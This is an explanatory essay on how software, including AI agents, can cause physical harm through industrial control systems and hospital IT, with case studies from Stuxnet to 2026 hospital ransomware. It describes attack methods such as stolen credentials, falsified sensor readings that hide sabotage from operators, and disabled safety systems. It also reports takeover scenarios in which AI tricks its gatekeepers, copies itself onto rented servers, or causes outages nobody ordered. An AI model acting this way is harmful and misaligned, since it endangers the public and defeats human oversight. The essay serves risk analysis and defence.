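# How AI systems without physical actuators could cause real-world harm through cyberattacks and connected infrastructure

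## How software without a body reaches equipment, patients and money

An AI system such as a large language model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces more of the same. It has no moving parts, but water utilities, power companies and factories already run pumps, breakers and valves that move when a digital command arrives. Engineers call these parts actuators. Hospitals and banks depend on digital records and orders in much the same way. A program that can send the right command, or get a person to send it, can therefore affect these systems without an actuator of its own. This is the usual reply to the common view that such a program is harmless unless someone gives it a robot, since anyone can ignore words on a screen or pull out the plug.

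Attackers used software to damage physical equipment long before AI systems could help them. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, followed instructions its developers had written in advance, and conventional malicious code of that sort caused most of the recorded physical harm from cyberattacks. Software can clearly break machines, but it is much less clear how much AI adds to that ability.

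### The "no body, no harm" claim

The argument that AI could cause harm without a body is older than today's AI systems. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, disputed the idea that "intelligence is no match for a gun". He replied that guns were invented by a species with unimpressive claws and teeth. His argument was about inventing new means of power, and the route he sketched relied on protein chemistry and molecular nanotechnology, not on existing infrastructure such as pumping stations.

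According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists hacking as one of six skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world, because it would give the AI hardware, money and infrastructure that others have built. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports that Bostrom thought withholding internet access and robotic arms could be useful early on, but that a superintelligence might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

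In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, the security specialist Schneier (2016) wrote that people were building a robot the size of the world without realising it. He was writing about the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections. He described the sensors as the internet's eyes and ears and actuators as its "hands and feet".

*Superintelligence FAQ*, also from 2016, answers the objection that a superintelligent AI would still be "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". It says the program would have all of human civilisation to work with, through persuasion and computer networks. Its example is a virus that spreads the AI to every computer in the world, including those that target nuclear weapons. This example is weak because the FAQ assumes the virus can reach those computers and doesn't explain how. Its argument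 about isolation is better. An AI in a sealed cave with no connections is useless until people act on its output, and once they do, for example by manufacturing a cancer drug it designed, that output affects the world outside.

Other writers dropped the assumption of vastly superhuman ability. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He grants that people could switch off the servers, but argues that the copies could recruit human allies to rent other servers for them. He assumes throughout that the AI systems are hostile and coordinate with each other. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*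 argues more briefly that a misaligned superhuman AI needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

These texts establish that software isn't safe merely because it lacks a body. They explain little about how hard it is to get from an internet connection to a moving pump, and sceptics have criticised that omission. In *Intelligence is not Enough*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2023) set out to compare the theoretical risks of AI with "the reality on the ground". He returned to the subject in 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, confirmed that many researchers there believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had cited the hacking of critical infrastructure as one way it might happen. Cantrill wrote that answers of this kind "always rely on hand-wavy extrapolation into the future" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a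 reasonable objection to a forecast of extinction, but it doesn't apply to the smaller claim that software can stop a pump or delay an operation, since conventional attacks have done both.

### From the office to the pump

A water utility has most of the systems that matter here. Its office staff send bills and answer email on ordinary computers, known as information technology (IT). Its treatment works and pumping stations have their own computers and networks, called operational technology (OT), which monitor and control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. These small industrial computers read sensors and switch pumps, valves, breakers and motors. Operators monitor levels and pressures on screens, where they can also send commands. The screens display whatever values the controllers report, so an attacker who falsifies those values can make the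 plant look normal while a tank fills.

The two most important defences are segmentation and safety systems. Segmentation separates the office network from the equipment network to keep a break-in on the office side from reaching the pumps. It is seldom perfect, because utilities often let engineers and contractors connect from home. A safety system is separate equipment that shuts down a process that leaves safe limits, regardless of the main controller's commands.

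Attackers often log in with stolen credentials, meaning an employee's real username and password, so they don't need any software to fail. One way to steal credentials is spearphishing, which BlueDot Impact's October 2025 essay *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* explains as tricking people into giving access. Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. The maker has usually published a repair, called a patch, for a known vulnerability, but many plants install patches late because doing so can mean halting the process. A vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day because the developers have had zero days to fix it. Attackers don't need a zero-day if they can find an old flaw that hasn't been patched.

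Ransomware is malicious code that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. It mostly hits office IT, but physical operations may also stop, either because the code spreads or because managers shut the plant down as a precaution.

An AI agent is a language model that other software has connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A person sets a goal. The model describes a next step in text, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then describes the step after that. The loop continues until the task is done or something stops it. This lets a program that produces only text log in to machines and change their settings. It can do only what its tools and credentials allow, which puts it in roughly the same position as a human hacker at a keyboard. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're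 digital?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same comparison.

### Four channels

However an attacker gets in, the attack causes harm through one of four channels. The channels differ in the last step before something outside the computer changes.

An attacker can command equipment directly by sending a false instruction to a programmable logic controller, which then speeds up a motor or opens a breaker. Stuxnet worked this way. The attacker needs access to the operational technology network and, usually, some understanding of the physical process.

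Attackers can also cause harm without touching the equipment, by making information unavailable. When ransomware encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital still has its surgeons and scanners, but staff cannot see allergies, test results or the day's operating list, so they postpone surgery and send ambulances elsewhere. These delays harm patients, and the attacker needs no medical knowledge to cause them. The amount of harm depends a good deal on whether the hospital can work from paper.

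Money usually moves when an institution accepts an instruction as valid. A bank treats a payment order with the right credentials or codes as genuine, and its own systems then make the transfer. An attacker who has those codes can empty an account while every machine involved works as designed. Someone with a doctor's stolen login can enter a medication order in the same way.

Finally, an attacker can deceive people into acting. An employee might pay a false invoice, or a technician might open a valve because a voice on the phone sounds like the manager's. If Anyone Builds It describes a mild example in which a language model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Unlike the use of a stolen payment code, deception relies on someone with real authority acting for false reasons. That person can stop it by calling the supposed sender back, whereas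 a bank's computer accepts a stolen code because the code is correct.

Real attacks mix these methods. A spearphishing message may trick a clerk into giving up a password that later unlocks the pump controls. The flooding that follows still belongs to the first channel, direct command, because the deception only gave the attacker access.

### A tank that overflows in two hours

Consider a water tank with 100 cubic metres of free space. A pump fills it while customers draw it down, and the net inflow, the amount pumped in minus the amount drawn off, is 50 cubic metres an hour. In normal running a PLC reads the level sensor and stops the pump near the top. An attacker breaks into the PLC and replaces that rule with a false command to keep pumping. The time to overflow is the free space divided by the net inflow:

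100 m³ ÷ 50 m³ per hour = 2 hours

During those two hours, the attacker controls the pump but has damaged nothing. Suppose the tank also has a float switch, which rises with the water and cuts the pump's power through its own wiring at a set height. If it trips once 90 cubic metres have come in, the pump stops after 1 hour 48 minutes, whatever the PLC commands. The switch protects the tank only because it is independent of the PLC. If the safeguard were a high-level alarm programmed into the same PLC, the attacker could delete it along with the stopping rule.

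An operator with enough warning can do the float switch's job. Someone who notices the rising level after one hour and drives 40 minutes to the site arrives with 20 minutes to spare and about 17 cubic metres of space left. If the attacker has also falsified the level on the operator's screen, the operator may not find out until a neighbour calls about water in the road.

The two hours also depend on how much water the town uses. If customers draw an extra 50 cubic metres an hour, the net inflow falls to zero and the tank never overflows, even with the false command still in force. An attacker who wants a reliable result therefore has to learn how the particular plant behaves. According to BlueDot Impact, an attacker targeting infrastructure must gain access, develop an attack, plant it, avoid detection and then carry it out, and must understand the physical process as well as the software.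 Reports that hackers "had access" to a utility often describe only the first of these steps.

Even a successful overflow may only waste water and soak a field. It becomes serious if an electrical room sits below the tank or the tank holds a hazardous liquid.

### The removal test

The tank attack does not require AI. A person with a stolen password could send the false command, and so could a few lines of conventional code. An AI system might shorten the weeks of study beforehand or let one person attack many tanks at once, but it would not shorten the two hours.

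The removal test can be applied to any incident by asking whether the same harm would have been possible, at similar cost, speed and scale, without the AI. The test has three possible results.

- AI was absent or unnecessary. The attackers used none, or used it for something they could have done about as easily themselves.
- AI made the attack cheaper, faster or wider. People could have caused the harm without it, but with more money, time or skill, or against fewer targets.
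- AI was necessary. No human team with conventional tools could have caused that harm on anything like the same terms.

Suppose a beginner attacks a water utility with a model's help and could not have done it alone. The case is hard to classify because the AI was indispensable to that person, but experts could have done the same thing without it. It belongs under "cheaper, faster or wider", which includes attacks that AI allows people to carry out with less skill. Such cases still matter because if many more people can mount an attack, there will probably be more attacks, even if each is of a familiar kind.

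The test also has to be applied to the harm, not just the break-in. A model may speed up the theft of office passwords while a person types the command that damages a pump. Investigators must also estimate how the same attack would have gone without AI, which they can rarely do precisely. When the evidence shows only that AI was present, sometimes nobody knows whether it made a difference to the harm.

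AI can enter an attack in four ways:

- AI-written code is attack software that someone drafted with a model's help and that then runs without one. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports a warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device central to the attacks on American water systems that began in July 2026.
- In an AI-operated intrusion, a model chooses and carries out many of the steps of a break-in for a human who sets the goal.
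- Model-calling malware queries an AI model, or carries one with it, while it runs. Its behaviour can therefore vary with what it finds on the victim's machine.
- An unsanctioned agent action is an act against a real system that neither the AI agent's operator nor any outside attacker asked for.

Knowing how attackers used AI does not settle the removal test. The officials' warning about the water systems is evidence of AI-written code, but programmers have always written attack scripts by hand, and the warning alone does not show how much time or skill the model saved. Likewise, an AI-operated intrusion may be a slower version of what a good human team would have done.

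The same test can be applied to forecasts, though they should not be counted as cases. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI tools will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster, turn off the lights and perhaps disable the backups too. He is predicting faster attacks of a known type. Dubber and Lazar (2025) go further in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, arguing that autonomous AI cyber-weapons create a credible path to catastrophe. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described to Axios a scenario in which a state that has already broken into the systems behind food and water supplies loses control of its AI agent, which then causes an outage the state never ordered. This could involve two kinds of AI involvement. The outage would be an unsanctioned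 agent action, and the break-in would be an AI-operated intrusion if an agent had carried it out. Without the AI, the intruders would still be inside the network, but there might well be no outage.

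## Stuxnet and the attacks on the power grids of Ukraine and Poland

The removal test is easy to apply to the early attacks on industrial equipment, because no AI model existed that could have helped. An early version of Stuxnet existed by 2007, and hackers first cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015. It is more useful to ask how many people and months the attackers needed, and how much they had to study the plant, because a model would have to reduce those requirements.

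### Stuxnet

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz separates uranium isotopes in gas centrifuges, tubes whose rotors normally spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. The centrifuges are grouped into cascades of 164. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the motors and valves. These control systems had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in.

The security company Symantec speculated that an insider or an unsuspecting contractor brought Stuxnet into the target facility, perhaps on a removable drive. It would then have copied itself across the local network and onto more removable drives until it reached a computer that engineers used to program the PLCs. Stuxnet exploited four Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not yet patched. The attackers had also compromised the digital certificates of two companies, which made Stuxnet's files look like legitimate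 drivers. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

Stuxnet spread far more widely than its developers needed. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. But Stuxnet changed a controller's program only if the controller matched a description in its code. The speed attack, the better known of its two methods of sabotage, required a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters made by either a Finnish manufacturer or one in Tehran. A frequency converter is a power supply that sets the speed of a motor. The motors also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), which includes the nominal speed of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, 1,064 hertz.

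Stuxnet then watched for almost two weeks. Once a minute it added up to 60 speed readings to a counter, which started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104:

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 per minute ≈ 18,533 minutes, or nearly 13 days

Two hours after that, Stuxnet ordered the converters up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then returned them to normal. About 27 days later it ordered them down to 2 hertz and back up, over a period of 50 minutes. Both orders could break a rotor. At 1,410 hertz the rotor wall moves at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium can stand only about 440 to 450. A rotor that slows down and speeds up again passes through speeds at which it vibrates, and it can crack each time. But the motors may never have reached the ordered speeds. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that they might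 have slowed by less than 200 hertz before the time ran out.

Stuxnet replayed recorded sensor readings to operators during an attack on the centrifuges' gas pressure, which was older and much more complicated than its attack on their speed. Popular accounts usually place the replay in the speed attack, which the control-system specialist Ralph Langner, in *To kill a centrifuge*, calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a Cascade Protection System, which shut valves around a failing centrifuge and vented gas when the pressure rose. Stuxnet closed valves so that gas flowed in but could not get out, and it probably falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the vents stayed shut. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before the attack, then replayed them in a loop to the control room and any alarm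 software. Symantec also found the replay in this early version of Stuxnet, along with code that stopped operators from changing the valves during an attack.

In the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the PLC's normal program, which updates the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those values would have frozen at the last normal figure. Nobody would have found this odd, because centrifuge speed is constant in normal operation. Langner thought staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

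Nobody had to direct Stuxnet during the sabotage. It could fetch updates from a server when it found an internet connection, but the computers that programmed the PLCs probably had none, so its developers built everything the sabotage required into the program. Its behaviour may seem to be judgement, but it was following a list of conditions that people had worked out in advance. That list could go out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over the years, and Langner concluded that those changes would have made the pressure attack useless.

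The amount of damage is uncertain. Albright and colleagues estimated it partly from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. From this and other data, Albright and colleagues inferred that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken, out of a peak of 8,692. IR-1 centrifuges normally failed at a rate of up to 10% a year, or up to about 870 a year at the plant's peak size, so the plant seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months. A bad batch of parts could also have caused this. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that Natanz used either make of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted, and the plant's output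 of enriched uranium rose over the same period.

Iran's then president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation said that the virus had done no harm. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. He also argued that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out so that Iranian engineers would blame their own equipment. A low count of broken centrifuges would therefore be equally consistent with that plan and with a failed attack.

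### Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to part of western Ukraine by remotely operating the grid's control systems. That spring they had used spearphishing emails to get into the office networks of three regional electricity distributors, and they had stolen the logins that staff used to reach the control systems. On the afternoon of the attack they took over the operators' workstations and opened breakers at about 30 substations, while some of the operators watched the cursors move on their screens. US government investigators estimated that about 225,000 customers lost power. Security Affairs, in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid*, gives 230,000 people and describes the blackout as the first that malware induced. That description is slightly imprecise, because malware helped the attackers get in but they opened the breakers themselves.

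The power was off for between one and six hours. The attackers had overwritten the software in the devices that passed commands to the substations, which made it difficult for the control rooms to close the breakers remotely. Technicians drove out and closed them by hand, which was possible because the substations still had working manual controls and crews who knew how to use them. The distributors ran parts of the network manually for months.

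In the attack of 17 December 2016, which hit one transmission substation north of Kyiv, the malware sent the commands itself. Researchers named it Industroyer. According to ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed it, Industroyer can communicate with equipment at energy companies through industrial control protocols, the message formats that such equipment accepts. Its developers had given it the addresses of the breakers and a start time. Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour before engineers switched to manual control and restored it.

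The hackers of 2015 needed a person to operate each workstation, whereas Industroyer issued the commands itself, so copies of it could in principle have struck many substations at once. In practice, the automated attack caused a smaller and shorter blackout than the manual one. Automating the attack also required getting every detail of the substation right beforehand. Industroyer contained a component for disabling protective relays, the devices that cut the power when a line overloads, but a programming error kept it from working.

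Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped an attack with a new version, Industroyer2, in April 2022. That October the same Russian group, which researchers call Sandworm, caused an outage during a wave of missile strikes. The attackers sent the commands through a substation's own control software, so they did not have to write malware that used its protocols. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers might have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months.

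### Triton

Stuxnet's pressure attack interfered with equipment that kept an unreliable process running. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where the danger was fire, explosion or the release of toxic gas. Their malware, Triton, could reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that run such a system.

An attacker who controls a safety system can order a needless shutdown, which costs the owner money. More seriously, the attacker can stop the system from acting when it should. This harms nobody until the process goes outside its limits, either by accident or because someone pushes it there through the ordinary controllers. An attacker who wants to be sure of an explosion therefore has to break into both the safety system and the ordinary controllers, and understand how they work together.

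The attackers in Saudi Arabia did not get that far. The safety controllers ran the same program on redundant processors and compared them. When the attackers loaded their code, the comparison failed and the controllers shut the plant down, as they were designed to do in case of doubt. Staff had blamed a similar shutdown in June on a fault. When it happened again in August, with nothing wrong in the process, the owner called in investigators, who found code in the safety controllers that nobody at the plant had written. If the attackers had loaded it correctly, the plant would have kept running with no sign that it had lost its protection.

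The attackers were capable enough to work out how to communicate with a specialised controller whose maker had not published its protocol, but they still made a mistake that they would probably have caught with more testing on an identical system. In 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack. Nobody has established what the attackers planned to do next.

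### Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. A combined heat and power plant generates electricity and pipes the leftover heat to homes. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covered most of the targets in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* and compared the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom.

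At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each site to the grid. They got in through internet-facing remote-access devices that required a password but no second proof of identity. Operators in this industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen login may have opened several. Much of the equipment inside still had factory-set passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software into some of the remote terminal units, small computers that report a site's condition to the grid company and pass on its commands, which made them restart endlessly. They deleted the files on others. They also disabled protective relays at two sites, wiped some operators' computers, and reset communication devices with new passwords and unreachable addresses so that repairs would take longer.

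The grid company could no longer see or control these sites, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating because the damaged units only relayed messages. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but its analyses indicated that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of the country's output.

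The larger of the two heat-and-power plants supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders explored its network and stole passwords between March and July, but CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people who broke in late in the year. On 29 December the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data. The plant's security software detected the wiper when it altered decoy files on the computers, and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The attackers changed the program and tried again the same day, but failed. ESET, which named it DynoWiper, found no function in it for commanding industrial equipment, so a successful attack would first have damaged the plant's data.

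CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a physical effect of the attack at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven in the morning, its steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the plant's managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Until the report came out, the attack seemed to have had no physical effect on any power plant. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had said in January that Poland had thwarted it, and ESET (2026) knew of no successful disruption.

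It had never seen this route before. The attackers went from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with remote sites. The network should have kept those sites apart, but a configuration error let devices on it connect to each other. The attackers searched the network from 18 December and found a controller at the heat-and-power plant that still had a factory-set password. The controller was also connected to the plant's own OT network, and the attackers got in through it. They then tried to log in to the plant's firewall but failed.

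The attackers spent a week studying the plant's network. On the 29th they switched several PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. Staff began recovery at around 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Good backups kept the stoppage short, as manual switching had for the Ukrainian distributors.

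Investigators disagree about who was responsible. ESET attributes the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, and the industrial security company Dragos blames ELECTRUM, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers matched those of a different group, Static Tundra, which the FBI has linked to Russia's security service.

At the manufacturing company, the attackers used a wiper script, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written the function that overwrites files. The function differed in style from the rest of the script and contained nonsensical comments. Its method looked faster than overwriting files completely, but was much slower in practice. The script had no connection with the stopped turbine. This use of AI to write code belongs under "absent or unnecessary", since the attackers already had DynoWiper and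 programmers have written wipers for years.

### What a model could have supplied

Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. The 2015 attackers spent more than half a year inside Ukrainian networks. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers needed only a week of study inside the network to stop a turbine.

Much of the difference comes from what the attackers wanted. To put a PLC into stop mode, they needed to reach it and know how to address that make of controller, but they didn't need to know much about the turbine it controlled. Stuxnet's developers wanted to damage centrifuges repeatedly without anyone noticing. They had to know the speed at which a particular aluminium rotor fails, the layout of the cascades and the behaviour of the pressure sensors, and they needed a replica of the control equipment for tests. Access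 to a plant may be enough to stop it, but attackers who want to break it in a chosen way also need to understand the industrial process.

The Natanz attackers knew the process extraordinarily well and found access harder, whereas the attackers at the Polish wind farms had access but lacked comparable knowledge. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* says that this kind of access could let attackers affect operations if they learned more about how specific sites are configured or reached many more sites at once. An AI model that supplied the missing knowledge could therefore have helped the attackers in Poland affect operations.

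Some of that knowledge is in public manuals and textbooks, which explain how PLCs work, what a protective relay does and how equipment formats its messages. A language model can plausibly explain this to a beginner or write code that uses it, and researchers have begun to measure this ability on simulated plants. A model might have saved Industroyer's developers weeks of programming. It would have helped less with Triton, because the attackers had to work out an unpublished protocol from the product itself.

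Details of a particular plant are private, so a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. Attackers steal them, as in Poland, where they downloaded emails and files about control systems and the modernisation of OT networks from victims' cloud accounts. People may need weeks to read that much material, especially in a foreign language, but a model could probably find the relevant drawings and device lists in hours. The attackers would still have to break in and take the documents first.

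A model could also help with the break-in, for example by writing spearphishing messages or trying stolen passwords against many sites, though attackers automated parts of this long ago. At the Polish wind farms, devices within each substation were damaged in order of network address, which CERT Polska took as a sign of at least partial automation. An ordinary script can do that when many sites have the same equipment and passwords. But when the script failed at one address, it did not go on to the rest. A model might have found out what was wrong and continued.

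Other parts of the work are physical. A model cannot carry a removable drive into Natanz or supply the hardware for a test plant. Testing matters because the developers of Triton and Industroyer both made errors that spoiled part of their attacks. A model could review such code and might find some of the mistakes, but it could not check its assumptions about a controller it had never run.

Three years after Stuxnet's discovery, Langner argued that copycats would not need the resources of a state, because the tactics were general even though the target was unusual. He thought that schools could teach the method and that programmers could eventually turn it into algorithms. The attacks described here only partly support his argument. Investigators have tied nearly all of them to states, and the attackers in Poland reached at least 30 energy sites without interrupting generation at any of them.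 However, they did stop a turbine at the smaller heat-and-power plant, using a forgotten password and a week of preparation, and a less experienced group with a capable model could plausibly do the same. Causing slow, disguised damage like Stuxnet's would still require much that a model could not provide.

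## Ransomware and other attacks on hospitals

Ransomware can harm hospital patients even if every ventilator and infusion pump keeps running, because doctors, nurses and laboratory staff rely on ordinary computers to identify patients and work out what is wrong with them.

### How a hospital works without its computers

Suppose an ambulance brings a man who has hit his head to a hospital whose computers are down. He is too confused to answer questions, and staff can't open the electronic record that shows he takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more dangerous. The CT scanner may still be able to scan him, but the images normally travel over the network to a radiologist, perhaps in another building. The laboratory can still test his blood, but without the computer that normally matches each tube to a patient and sends the result to the ward, somebody has to phone the result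 through or carry it on paper.

Every step takes longer on paper, and staff can misplace a decimal point or file a result under the wrong name each time they copy something by hand. They also lose the software that warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* suggests that drug errors may become more frequent without electronic records.

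Staff who work more slowly treat fewer patients, so managers postpone planned operations and ask ambulance crews to take emergencies elsewhere. This diversion keeps an overloaded department from accepting patients it cannot treat safely, but someone with a stroke or a heart attack then spends longer in the ambulance. The same paper reports that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care.

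Some of the disruption comes from managers who shut down uninfected systems as a precaution. This is probably the right decision in most cases, but staff lose access to the information just as they would if the attackers had encrypted it.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a ransomware program called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. It reached the National Health Service (NHS) in England because many NHS computers had the flaw, not because anyone had targeted the NHS. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and the NHS's national IT body had twice told hospitals to install it. That body had also checked the cyber-security of 88 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

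According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the WannaCry attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without being locked out. Some had switched off email and other systems as a precaution, and others could not see records or test results they shared with an infected trust.

NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. That count left out follow-up outpatient appointments, so officials used the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Urgent referrals for possible cancer were cancelled for at least 139 patients. Five trusts diverted ambulances, but nobody recorded how many patients this affected.

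NHS England identified 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment infected with WannaCry, about 1% of the total, and staff disconnected others to protect them. Medical devices such as MRI scanners sometimes run an old version of Windows, so WannaCry could lock them as it would an office computer. It didn't change any readings or doses, and had no code to do so.

The trusts reported no cases of harm to patients. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack. They found no increase in deaths, but called deaths a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* did find an association between WannaCry's impact on hospitals and a higher mortality index in 2017. But that index covers the whole year and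 the disruption lasted about a week, so differences between the hospitals seem a more likely explanation.

WannaCry involved no AI, so it easily passes the removal test. It also shows that malicious code can spread across the world within hours by following a fixed rule. An AI model might have chosen victims better, but it could hardly have made the code spread much faster. WannaCry's developers designed it to contact a particular web address and stop locking files if it got an answer. A security researcher activated this "kill switch" on the first evening, which limited the damage.

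### Synnovis and Change Healthcare

On 3 June 2024 criminals disrupted several London hospitals by attacking one company, Synnovis, which runs laboratories for them, whereas WannaCry had infected many trusts separately. The hospitals' own records and scanners still worked, but Synnovis could not process blood tests at the normal speed. HSJ, a trade journal for the health service, reports that a review of possible harm from the attack covered three hospital trusts, two mental health trusts, and GP surgeries and other primary care in six boroughs.

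Blood transfusion was among the services that suffered most. Laboratories normally cross-match blood before a transfusion, mixing a little of the patient's with the donor's to check that they are compatible. According to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*, the affected trusts could not do this and had to use type O blood, which most patients can receive safely. Type O donors are limited in number, so a long outage at one laboratory company can reduce the supply for hospitals that were not attacked. The two most affected trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures over several months. NHS England counted fewer cancelled appointments across the whole country during WannaCry, although the two counts cover very different lengths of time.

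One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital trust's investigation found "a number of contributing factors", according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. One was a long wait for a blood test result, which the trust attributed to the attack. The trust did not publish the other factors or say how much the wait mattered. Its statement is unusually direct evidence that an attack on data contributed to a death, but it does not show that the patient would have survived if the result had come promptly.

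Change Healthcare, a US company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies but does not treat patients. In February 2024 criminals encrypted its systems, which the company then disconnected. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They had been in the company's systems for nine days before they released the ransomware.

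After the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims, pharmacists across the US could no longer check what a patient's insurance would pay for. Some patients had to choose between paying the full price and leaving without their medicine. Doctors' requests for the approval that many insurers require before certain treatments stalled. Hospitals and small practices could not send in claims, so they went unpaid for completed work. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. The association was asking the government for financial help at the time, so its members had a reason to stress the damage, but pharmacies and doctors reported similar problems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and still needed months to restore its services.

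Neither attack required AI, and investigators have not reported any use of it. In both cases, the harm spread widely because many hospitals relied on one supplier. The attackers at Change Healthcare could have used a model to find an important target, but the company's size was publicly known, and they got in with a stolen password.

### Attacks in 2026

On 19 February 2026 the University of Mississippi Medical Center, one of the state's largest health systems, announced a ransomware attack. The centre closed all 35 of its clinics, which treat conditions from cancer to chronic pain, and cancelled planned procedures. Its emergency rooms stayed open, and doctors used pen and paper. The centre had taken down all of its IT systems as a precaution, according to a vice chancellor quoted in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026), so doctors may have lost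 access to some systems that the attackers had not encrypted. The clinics reopened on 2 March after staff regained access to patient records (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Hughes's *Signature Healthcare diverts ambulances amid cyberattack* reports that after an attack in April, Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts diverted ambulances and its owner cancelled chemotherapy infusions, while surgery continued. An incident at the University of New Mexico's hospitals caused more concern because the main hospital in Albuquerque has the state's only trauma centre of the highest level. When it turned ambulances away, New Mexico had no other emergency department equipped for the most serious injuries. NDTV's *US Hospital Network Closes Clinics, Diverts Ambulances After Cyberattack* reports that services began to resume later the same day and that the nature of the attack was unclear.

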